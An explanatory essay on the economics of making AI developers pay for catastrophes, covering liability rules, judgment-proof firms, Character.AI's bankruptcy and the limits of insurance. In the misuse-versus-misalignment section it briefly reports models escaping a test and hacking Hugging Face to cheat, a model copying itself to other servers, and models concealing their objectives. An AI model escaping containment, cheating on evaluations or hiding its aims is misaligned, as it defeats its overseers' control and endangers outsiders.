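# Whether liability, insurance and shared danger make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophe

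## What it means for a harm to be priced into a developer's decisions

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains large AI models and sells access to them. The harms that worry safety researchers most, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its makers' control, could kill many people who never used the product. Economists who study accidents start from the idea that any dangerous business will spend more on preventing harm if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. An AI developer might expect to pay through lawsuits or insurance premiums, and it might also expect its own people to suffer in the disaster. How much of a catastrophe's cost reaches the developer in these ways affects how carefully it builds its most powerful systems.

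The choice is sharpest just before a release, when a laboratory has a finished model and its safety staff ask for another billion dollars of testing and safeguards, or for three more months. OpenAI faced a version of this in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and the company still had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Spending another billion dollars would be noticeable for a firm of this size, but far from ruinous. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the company's sales at a yearly pace of about $50 billion, so a billion dollars is roughly one week's revenue. The cost of a three-month delay is harder to estimate. Older models go on selling, so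 the loss is whatever extra the new one would have earned, plus any ground that rivals gain in the meantime.

A laboratory weighs the cost of precautions against what it expects to lose if the model does harm. When most of that harm would fall on strangers, a laboratory that counts only its own losses will spend less on precautions than someone who counted every victim's loss.

### Externality and the internalised share

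An externality is a cost of someone's activity that falls on others, so that person doesn't factor it into their decisions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives an example in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. OpenAI sells a product to a customer, and its use endangers a third party. The price that OpenAI and the customer agreed on does not reflect that danger. Internalising the cost means bearing it and therefore taking it into account.

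Developers bear part of the cost of harm to their customers even without being sued, because customers who can see a danger pay less for the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic literature and finds that liability therefore matters less when accidents harm customers than when they harm outsiders. A pandemic or a large cyberattack would mostly harm outsiders. Goodwill may lead developers to take some care to protect them, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes developers as facing competitive pressure against precaution.

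Moving the cost back also requires establishing who caused the harm, because an externality "can be internalised only if it can be traced to an actor" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). This is often difficult with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that full information about companies' risk management is not public.

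How much care, then, ought a developer to take? The usual benchmark comes from Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if it happens. The total expected cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*

and the efficient level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. In practice that means spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, where expected harm is probability times size and includes harm to everyone. Some risk remains at that point, because removing it would cost more than it saves.

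The internalised share measures how far a developer's own calculation departs from the benchmark. It is the expected cost to the developer divided by the expected cost to everyone. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost $1,000 million. The developer would lose $200 million of that in repairs and lost sales, and strangers would lose the rest. The expected cost to everyone is $10 million and the expected cost to the developer is $2 million, so the internalised share is 20%. Now suppose the developer can buy three safety measures, one after another.

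| Measure | Cost | Probability of accident | Expected harm prevented, everyone | Expected harm prevented, developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5 million | 1% to 0.5% | $5 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | 0.5% to 0.2% | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| C | $2 million | 0.2% to 0.1% | $1 million | $0.2 million |

The efficient choice is to buy measures A and B but not C, which costs twice what it saves. A developer that considers only its own losses buys only A, because B would cost it $1 million and save it $0.6 million. Strangers would have paid for B, but they have no part in the decision.

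When a developer bears only a small share of the expected harm, its safety spending falls less than proportionately, because the cheapest measures pay for themselves even then. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, imagines a company that bears only $40 million, or 8%, of a $500 million expected harm, because it cannot lose more than it owns. On Baker's assumed curve, where each further dollar of safety work achieves less than the one before, the company spends $13.3 million, which is 38% of the efficient $35.2 million. Spending and remaining expected harm still total about $122 million, against $44 million at the efficient level. Baker invented the curve, so the example supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

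When the possible harm is mass death, the benchmark produces very large sums. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the danger from AI is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, six times OpenAI's annual sales. Weil's version of the standard is that a laboratory should be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

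Even bearing the full share of the harm would not guarantee that a developer takes efficient care, because it acts on its own estimate of the odds. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that can either try a system on a limited group first or release it to everybody. The developer chooses badly both because it does not bear all the harm to outsiders and because it is more optimistic about that harm than the rest of society. These two faults can look identical from outside, since a firm that would pay for all the harm but thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it is will take the same care as a well-informed firm that would pay for 10% of the harm.

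Developers sometimes test a model before releasing it widely. Guerreiro and his co-authors cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Claude Mythos model to selected users, and OpenAI's delay in September is another example. Such decisions suggest that the company expects to bear some of the cost of a possible harm, or that its leaders care about outsiders for other reasons, but they don't show what share of that cost the company expects to bear.

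### Care, activity and the two rules of liability

Care is the money a developer spends, or the delay it accepts, to make a harm less likely or less severe. Activity is how much it builds, and how fast. For a driver, care is attention at the wheel and activity is the number of miles driven. In September 2026, OpenAI paused all training of its most advanced models, which reduced its activity, though the stated purpose was to add safeguards before continuing. A week later it took care by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

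Shavell (1980) developed this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. It matters because the two basic rules of accident law treat activity differently. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is the ordinary rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

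Strict liability and negligence would both lead the developer in the table to buy measure B. Under strict liability, it must compensate the strangers for their $800 million, so its share of the loss rises to 100% and B becomes well worth its price. Under negligence, suppose a court defines reasonable care as A plus B. A developer that skipped B would owe full damages after an accident, so it buys B to avoid owing anything. Once it has bought B, it bears none of the strangers' remaining losses.

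Those losses matter for activity, meaning whether and how often developers release models. With A and B in place, the accident still has a 0.2% chance of happening, which is an expected cost of $2 million. Together with the $1.5 million spent on care, the release has an expected cost to society of $3.5 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears all of that. Under negligence, it bears only $1.9 million, which covers care and its own expected losses. If the release is worth $3 million to the developer, it will go ahead under negligence, even though the full cost exceeds the benefit, but not under strict liability. Across many models, negligence therefore leads developers to build too much, too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a related result for the spread of AI through the economy, where firms that do not bear all the damage adopt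 the technology at the wrong pace.

Negligence also depends on a court knowing what reasonable care is. Shavell's 2008 entry on liability for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* lists research and development among the kinds of behaviour that are hard to include in that standard. This is a problem for AI, where much of the useful care would be research. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence would push developers only towards well-established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Strict liability would reward developers for finding new practices.

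Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil was replying, worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. The worry has a sound economic basis, because AI may benefit people who never pay for those benefits, and a developer that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit could build too little. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the beneficial work directly, and that exempting developers from paying for harms is a poorly targeted subsidy. His answer holds if governments provide those subsidies. If they don't, the best level of activity depends on whether the benefits developers don't collect are larger than the harms they don't pay for, and the table's $3 million would need correcting for both.

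### Two kinds of catastrophe and three sizes of harm

Misuse occurs when someone outside the developer uses a model to cause harm, such as a terrorist group that gets a model's help in building a biological weapon. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. A small real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity exercise. The models stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

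In the bioweapon case, a court may place much of the blame on the criminal who stands between developer and victim, but the Hugging Face break-in involved no such person. It also happened during testing, so a developer that counted only the expected cost of releasing the model would have missed it. Trout had used a more serious accident of this type, in which a model copies itself to other servers during testing, as an example of a catastrophe that harms outsiders.

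Whether a harm is priced into a developer's decisions depends at least as much on its size as on its cause. A firm can pay for some harms. In Weil's example, a misaligned system deceives a hundred patients into joining a clinical trial, and each suffers $100,000 of injury. A large developer could pay the $10 million total from a few hours' revenue.

Other harms would bankrupt the developer. American regulators value a life at around $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, 120,000 deaths would come to $1.2 trillion, about Anthropic's entire market value as given in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI* (Parekh, 2026). Courts tend to award less than that for a death, but the company would fail well before its liabilities reached its market value, and victims would not be paid for whatever exceeded its assets.

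The most extreme harms leave no court to sue in, because either nobody survives or the legal system has stopped working. Weil groups these with harms that would bankrupt the developer as "practically noncompensable". The two kinds still affect a developer's incentives differently, because bankruptcy at least takes the company from its owners through a legal process they can foresee.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate victims after a harm, which a developer anticipates as an expected cost. Insurance turns that expected cost into a premium due now, if an insurer will accept the risk, but private insurers generally won't cover the largest losses. Shared fate is the exposure of a developer's own leaders, staff and investors to the catastrophe it might cause, and it doesn't depend on the courts. Weil grants that anyone who destroys the world dies too, but doubts that people feel the prospect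 of their own death as strongly as they would feel the loss of eight billion lives and everything that would have come after them.

Investors also use the phrase "priced in" about share prices, and the two meanings are easy to confuse because Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The first question here is whether the expected harm changes what the developer does. A share price reflects only the part of the harm that would reach shareholders. For the developer in the table with no liability and only measure A in place, a perfectly informed investor would value the company $1 million lower because of the remaining risk, but would not subtract the $4 million of expected loss to strangers. Share prices affect safety indirectly, when managers who fear a fall in the stock spend more on care to prevent it.

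## How a company's limited assets cap what lawsuits can threaten

A court can award any sum in damages but can collect only what the defendant has. A defendant that cannot pay the full award is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that firms, like individuals, can cause more harm than their assets and liability insurance would cover. Such a firm stands to lose less from a lawsuit than the harm it causes, and Shavell modeled how much less care it takes as a result.

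The benchmark for efficient care minimises *x + p(x)H*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of disaster and *H* the harm. The model adds the firm's worth, *W*, meaning everything it could lose in court. Under strict liability, the firm wants the smallest possible value of

*x + p(x) · min(H, W)*

where min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the two numbers. If the harm exceeds the firm's worth, the firm loses *W* and the victims go without the rest.

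Spending should stop when one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Write −*p′(x)* for the fall in the probability of disaster that one more dollar buys. Society's stopping point is then

−*p′(x)* · *H* = 1

and the stopping point of a firm with *W* below *H* is

−*p′(x)* · *W* = 1

Each dollar of care achieves less than the one before, so the firm stops at a lower level of spending. If even the first dollar saves it less than a dollar, it spends nothing. The firm's spending no longer depends on *H*.

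### A ten-trillion-dollar disaster

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if its developer takes no precautions, and that every $1.4 billion spent on precautions halves the chance. If the developer spends *x* billion dollars, the chance of disaster is *p(x)* = 0.02 · e^(−*x*/2). Suppose also that the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, or 10,000 in billions of dollars. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives a higher figure, $16 trillion, as an estimate of what Covid cost the United States.

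If *x* is spending on care in billions of dollars, more care lowers the probability at a rate of 0.01 · e^(−*x*/2) per billion. Society should stop spending where 0.01 · e^(−*x*/2) · 10,000 = 1, which gives *x* = 2 ln 100, or about $9.2 billion. A firm worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so 1,000 replaces 10,000 and the firm stops at 2 ln 10, or about $4.6 billion. A firm worth $100 billion spends nothing, because the first dollar of care only breaks even and every later dollar loses money.

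| Firm's worth ($ billions) | Care it chooses | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2% | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.2% | 20 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.02% | 2 | 2 |

The trillion-dollar firm would pay for a tenth of the harm and takes half the efficient amount of care. Taking the other half would cut the risk by a further factor of ten. The last column is the same in every row because the two larger firms cut their own expected loss to $2 billion and the smallest starts there. A finance department that looked only at that number would find the three firms equally safe.

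If the possible harm grows to $100 trillion, efficient care rises to $13.8 billion, which would bring the risk down to 0.002%. The trillion-dollar firm still spends $4.6 billion and runs a risk of 0.2%, because it cannot lose more than its trillion dollars. The expected harm it leaves to others rises from $18 billion to $198 billion. Lawsuits would give a laboratory in this position reason to respond to evidence that a disaster was more likely than it had thought, since that raises its own expected loss, but no reason to spend more on learning that the disaster would kill ten times as many people.

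Low assets also affect which projects go ahead. Shavell (2005) shows that people who could not pay for the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often. Releasing the model in the example costs the trillion-dollar firm $6.6 billion in care and expected losses but costs society $24.6 billion, so the firm will go ahead with any release worth more to it than $6.6 billion. For the firm worth $100 billion, the release costs the firm $2 billion and society $200 billion.

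A negligence rule can produce efficient care from firms with fewer assets than strict liability requires. Suppose a court sets reasonable care at the efficient $9.2 billion. A firm that complies spends that sum and owes nothing after a disaster. The trillion-dollar firm still does better by ignoring the standard, at a total cost of $6.6 billion. But the cost of ignoring it rises with the firm's worth, and a firm worth more than about $3.7 trillion would comply. Strict liability would produce the same care only from a firm worth the whole $10 trillion. For this reason, Shavell preferred negligence for injurers with limited assets. His argument weighs against strict liability, but it assumes the court knows how much care is efficient.

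### When low assets make care cheaper

In one respect, having little money can encourage care. The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed in 1990 that a firm facing bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, a complication that Trout reviews. If a ruinous accident is as likely as not, a dollar spent on care costs the firm only 50 cents on average, because half the time it would have lost that dollar anyway. The firm's problem becomes

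*x + p(x) · (W − x)*

since it can lose only what it has not already spent. At the stopping point, a dollar of care costs the firm 1 − *p(x)* dollars. In theory the discount can be large enough to make a poor firm too careful.

For rare disasters the discount is close to zero. At a risk of 0.2%, a dollar of care costs the firm 99.8 cents. The discount encourages spending on care, but that spending also leaves the firm with slightly less to lose, which weakens its incentive to spend more. In the example, the two effects together lower the trillion-dollar firm's spending by about $5 million out of $4.6 billion.

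Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. If a firm believed this of its own models, its precautions would in effect be discounted by 10% to 25%, because that is the chance that the money spent on them would otherwise have gone to victims. However, Amodei's estimate is for AI as a whole, and it includes outcomes in which nobody would be left to collect damages. In those outcomes the firm would have no payment to victims to avoid, so it would get no discount.

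The discount also helps only with precautions that make an accident less likely. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) show in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that these injurers never take too much care when care only reduces the size of the harm. Some AI safeguards are of this kind. A monitoring system might catch a runaway model after an hour instead of a week, cutting the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion. At a risk of 0.2%, this would save society $16 billion in expected harm. A firm worth $1 trillion would save nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

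### Shareholders, rescues and missing courts

So far *W* has stood for everything the firm owns. The people who decide how much care to take may stand to lose less than that, and the law lets them arrange this.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. An investor with $10 billion in the bank and $100 million in an AI company can lose only the $100 million. Trout considers Elon Musk's company xAI less likely to be judgment-proof than other start-ups, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion when Trout wrote. But victims of an xAI model would have no claim on Musk's fortune merely because he owned shares. Musk might choose to rescue the company, though he would gain from doing so only if it was worth more than the damages it owed.

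Founders can still be liable for what they did themselves. Kentucky's attorney general has sued the makers of the chatbot service Character.AI and its founders personally, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). But founders' money can be harder to reach. Miller (2025) reported in *Parents lose US court bid to see Character.AI founders' personal financial documents* that a federal judge refused, for the time being, to make the same founders give their tax returns and bank statements to parents who were suing over their son's suicide.

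A parent company is a shareholder too, so limited liability usually protects it from claims against its subsidiaries. In the 1960s, some New York taxi owners divided their fleets among companies with two cabs each, so an injured pedestrian could sue only the company that owned the cab. A large technology group could likewise place its most dangerous research in a thinly funded subsidiary. Borrowing also leaves less for accident victims, because lenders who hold a company's assets as security collect first.

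Owners may also be less careful if they expect the government to save the company, an effect economists call "charity hazard". If the owners of the trillion-dollar firm see an even chance of a rescue that preserves their investment, they act as if the firm were worth $500 billion. They spend $3.2 billion on care, and the risk doubles to 0.4%. A rescue that saves the business but wipes out the shareholders leaves their incentive to be careful intact. In 2008 the American government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for its support, leaving the old shareholders with about a fifth.

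Rescuing an AI developer can be reasonable. Friedman, who wants developers to pay more for catastrophes, suggests rescuing one if it is close to a safety breakthrough, or if its failure would pass its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. A developer could predict that reasoning before any disaster and count on being rescued.

Insolvency is a different problem from courts that stop working. Even a firm with ample money pays nothing if a war or a severe pandemic stops the courts from hearing claims. If the trillion-dollar firm expects half of all disasters on this scale to have that effect, its expected payment halves and it again spends $3.2 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw a related distinction in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* between firms that cannot pay and injurers whom nobody catches. Larger assets make a firm easier to deter when the problem is insolvency,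 but only for disasters that leave courts able to collect them.

A lawsuit also needs someone to bring it. After a death, the claim passes to the victim's relatives or estate. Human extinction would leave neither, and current rules give no claim to the future people it would prevent from existing, however much money the developer has.

### Evidence from polluting industries

Researchers can test Shavell's prediction using environmental damage, because cleaning up a site can cost more than a small company owns. Three studies have found the effect he predicted.

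In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied industries that expose workers to toxic substances. Because the resulting diseases can take decades to appear, a large firm that leaves the dangerous work to a small one may leave future claimants with no one to sue who could pay them. Ringleb and Wiggins compared the growth of small companies in more and less hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%. This comparison is the weakest of the three because industries differ in many ways besides their hazards.

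In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond, or a similar guarantee, that the state could draw on if they failed to clean up their wells. The rule took effect at different times for different producers, so Boomhower could compare those that already had to comply with those still waiting. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil output by about 4% on average, while groundwater contamination and other environmental problems fell sharply. Some producers had apparently been viable only because they would never have to pay for the damage they caused.

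In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied how large corporate groups responded to a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country more than in others, so they could compare factories whose parents gained protection with factories whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. The subsidiaries had invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and changes in production did not explain the rise.

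The Texas and Supreme Court studies are good evidence that the cap on liability changes behaviour, both in wealthy corporate groups and in small firms. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for AI. Polluters also face inspectors and permits, which limit how careless they can become when liability weakens. None of the three studies covers a firm worth a trillion dollars or an accident that kills thousands of people at once.

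### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a small AI company whose chatbots play fictional and historical characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It faced lawsuits from families over teenagers who killed or harmed themselves after using the service. The lawsuits were one cause of the bankruptcy among several. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt and also pointed to the high cost of developing its technology, as Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

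Character.ai's business raised little at auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for some of its legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will raise about $45 million, less than the company's debts even before bankruptcy costs.

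The families cannot expect to pursue the new owner. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer's November contract also requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for users' conversations before the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Anyone with a claim over those conversations must therefore seek payment from the old company, where secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first.

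The amount the families will recover is still unsettled. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the proceeds will be divided afterwards. American regulators value a life at $10 million, and at that figure five deaths would exhaust all the cash from the sales. Some families had also sued Google, which has far more money, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

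Character.AI had once been worth much more. In 2024 Google paid it $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring its founders back to Google, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit in Frustration* (2024). Character.AI used money from that deal to buy out its investors before the first family sued over a suicide. Shavell's *W* is what a firm has when the judgment comes, so owners who can take money out beforehand have less reason to worry about the verdict.

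### Trillion-dollar companies and larger harms

The leading developers are thousands of times larger than Character.AI. Trout asks whether they could pay $20 billion in damages, a sum he chose because it is about the most insurance any single company seems able to buy. He leaves open how large an AI catastrophe might be.

Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout was less sure of the start-ups in 2025. Most of their value lay in software and skilled employees, and neither would be worth much to creditors after a collapse. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave. Trout thought a $20 billion judgment could bankrupt Mistral or Cohere, and perhaps OpenAI, then worth $300 billion. He thought Anthropic, worth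 about $60 billion, might survive by raising more money from investors.

Those valuations are badly out of date. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026 (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026). Its public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026), and it ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI's last valuation as of June was $852 billion, and its latest target valuation is $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

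Anthropic would now pass Trout's test. A $20 billion judgment would have equaled a third of the company's value in 2025, but is about 1% of the company's value on its first day of trading. Anthropic raised six times the amount of that judgment from its share sale and an accompanying private placement. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, according to Friedman, and Anthropic could probably survive damages of that size too.

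A harm of $1 trillion would be harder for Anthropic to pay for. Its market value is higher than that, but market value is what investors will pay for future profits, and the company can't give victims profits it hasn't made yet. The money it raised in November would cover about 12% of the bill. In May its sales were running at $47 billion a year, so $1 trillion was more than 20 years of revenue. Victims might have to accept shares instead, as asbestos claimants did when the manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt, and those shares would be worth much less after the disaster. Anthropic's value fell by about $250 billion between the opening price and the close on its first day of trading, even though nothing had gone wrong with its models.

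The prospect of losing money encourages owners to take care, and their loss can differ from the amount victims would receive. If a disaster destroys a company worth $1.75 trillion, its shareholders lose $1.75 trillion even if what is left of it sells for a twentieth of that. Liability for $1 trillion of harm might therefore still give the owners a strong reason for caution while leaving many victims unpaid.

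A company's incentive to prevent harm also stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's full value. A disaster as costly to the United States as Covid would cost about nine times Anthropic's first-day value, so the company would bear about 11% of the harm. On the curve in the worked example, it would leave the risk of that disaster at 0.11%, compared with an efficient level of 0.0125%. If the harm were $100 trillion, the company would bear less than 2% of it.

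Higher valuations have narrowed the gap between a harm of a given size and what a company could pay for it. On the same curve, a company worth $60 billion spends nothing on care and one worth $1.75 trillion spends $5.7 billion. But investors pay more for Anthropic partly because its models are more capable, and more capable models can also do more damage. If the possible harm has grown as fast as the company's valuation, Anthropic would bear no larger a share of it than in 2025.

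Trout concludes that being judgment-proof (unable to pay full damages) is not the main reason for large developers to take too little care, which surprised him because he and Weil had both argued the opposite in earlier work. His test supports this for a harm of $20 billion. Friedman, who has Covid in mind, concludes that no AI firm could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe. The two disagree less than they seem to, since Friedman is considering a harm almost a thousand times larger than Trout's.

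Trout also makes an argument that does not depend on the size of the harm. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash ready for accidents. He suspects that the race for market share matters more to them. He adds that Shavell's model counts only a firm's present assets and leaves out future profits, what the firm would forfeit in bankruptcy, and motives other than money.

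The calculations for Anthropic already include future profits, because they used the company's market value, which reflects them. The doubt about Altman and Musk is more serious, but it weakens the case for liability at every size of harm. If the prospect of losing $80 billion barely affects a developer's decisions, removing the cap on its losses may not affect them much either. Baker, Friedman and Shavell all assume that firms respond to the sums they stand to lose. The evidence from Texas and the Supreme Court's ruling supports this assumption for oil producers and factories, but it may not hold for AI developers, who are competing to build the most powerful technology in the world.

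## Why insurers cannot carry the largest losses, and what insurance does to care

A company with liability insurance pays a premium every year, and the insurer pays the damages if the company causes an accident, up to the policy's limit. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. Without insurance, the risk costs the developer nothing in 99 years out of 100, and a manager who plans to stay for three years will probably have left before anything goes wrong. An insurer would charge at least the expected loss of $200 million a year, which would appear in every annual budget. Trout calls this drawing the expected losses forward.

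A premium encourages care only if it falls when care rises. Suppose $50 million a year of extra monitoring would halve the chance of the accident. If the insurer can check the monitoring, it can cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, which saves the developer more than the monitoring costs. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays at $200 million whatever the developer does. The developer then saves nothing by monitoring, and it doesn't have to worry about damages either, because the insurer will pay them. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard.

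Insurance could also raise the amount at stake above what the developer owns, but only by the size of the policy. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, a firm worth $1 trillion spent $4.6 billion on care. With a $20 billion policy whose premium tracked its care perfectly, the firm would minimise

*x + p(x) · (20 + 1,000)*

in billions of dollars, where the 20 reaches it through the premium and the 1,000 is the firm itself. It would spend about $40 million more on care, and the risk would fall from 0.2% to 0.196%. The firm would not choose to buy this policy, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way and the payout would go to victims. Trout concludes that only a legal requirement would make such firms insure.

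### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers can carry a risk cheaply when they hold many policies with independent losses, can estimate those losses, and could survive the largest one. To encourage care, they also need to see how careful each policyholder is. The risk of a catastrophe caused by AI meets all four conditions poorly.

When claims are independent, an insurer can predict its total payments. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each carrying a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about $10 million, so $30 million of spare capital is enough for almost any year. If a single fault would trigger all 10,000 claims together, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It therefore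 needs nearly $10 billion of spare capital. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, premiums must rise by almost $500 million a year, to about six times the expected loss.

Even a weak link between policies does most of the damage. With *n* policies, the standard deviation of the average loss is

*σ* · √((1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation for one policy and *ρ* is the correlation between any two. Selling more policies shrinks the first term under the root and leaves the second alone. At a correlation of 1%, the yearly swings in the example are about $100 million instead of $10 million.

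AI creates links of this kind between businesses that otherwise have little in common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. An insurer can normally spread its risk by covering a hospital, a bank and an airline, because their losses are largely unrelated. But if all three rely on one model, a flaw in its latest update reaches them on the same day. Insuring the developers themselves is harder still, because the handful at the frontier are too few to spread the losses across.

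Estimating the loss is difficult because the technology changes faster than claims accumulate. Trout and Koyejo's group estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve a weaker product. They also compared public indices of AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew much faster, so the number of incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They acknowledge that the underlying data are noisy. A falling rate of small incidents is also little help in estimating a rare catastrophe. Over the same period the worst incidents became more serious, from an invented airline refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

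Insurers can sometimes cope with scarce data. Trout reviewed how they had priced several kinds of catastrophe and found that they did reasonably well with dangers they had thought about. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Insurers have at least heard of engineered pandemics and models that escape control, though nobody has seen either happen at scale.

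An insurer can always cap its loss by writing a limit into the policy. The developer then bears any losses above the limit, and once its money runs out, the victims bear the rest.

Insurers also find it hard to observe how much care a developer takes. They can ask for audits or hire experts to attack a model's safeguards, but most of the people who understand these systems work for the developers. The developers themselves may not know how safe a model is. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer that depends on the developer's own tests would share that uncertainty.

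### How much cover exists

Trout based his ceiling of about $20 billion for one company's insurance on the largest policies he could find, for airlines and nuclear operators. Each is in the low billions, and a few companies combine several. American property and casualty insurers, which cover things such as homes, cars and liability, hold a total surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe. They promise far more in total, perhaps $30 trillion to $45 trillion, because they don't expect every policyholder to claim the maximum at once.

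A $10 trillion disaster would cost nine times insurers' entire surplus, and $20 billion of cover would pay for 0.2% of the loss. Even a $1 trillion claim would use up almost all the capital that also backs claims for hurricanes and car crashes.

The practical ceiling on insurance for AI catastrophes is much lower than $20 billion. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit. Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of cover and does nothing else to increase the supply.

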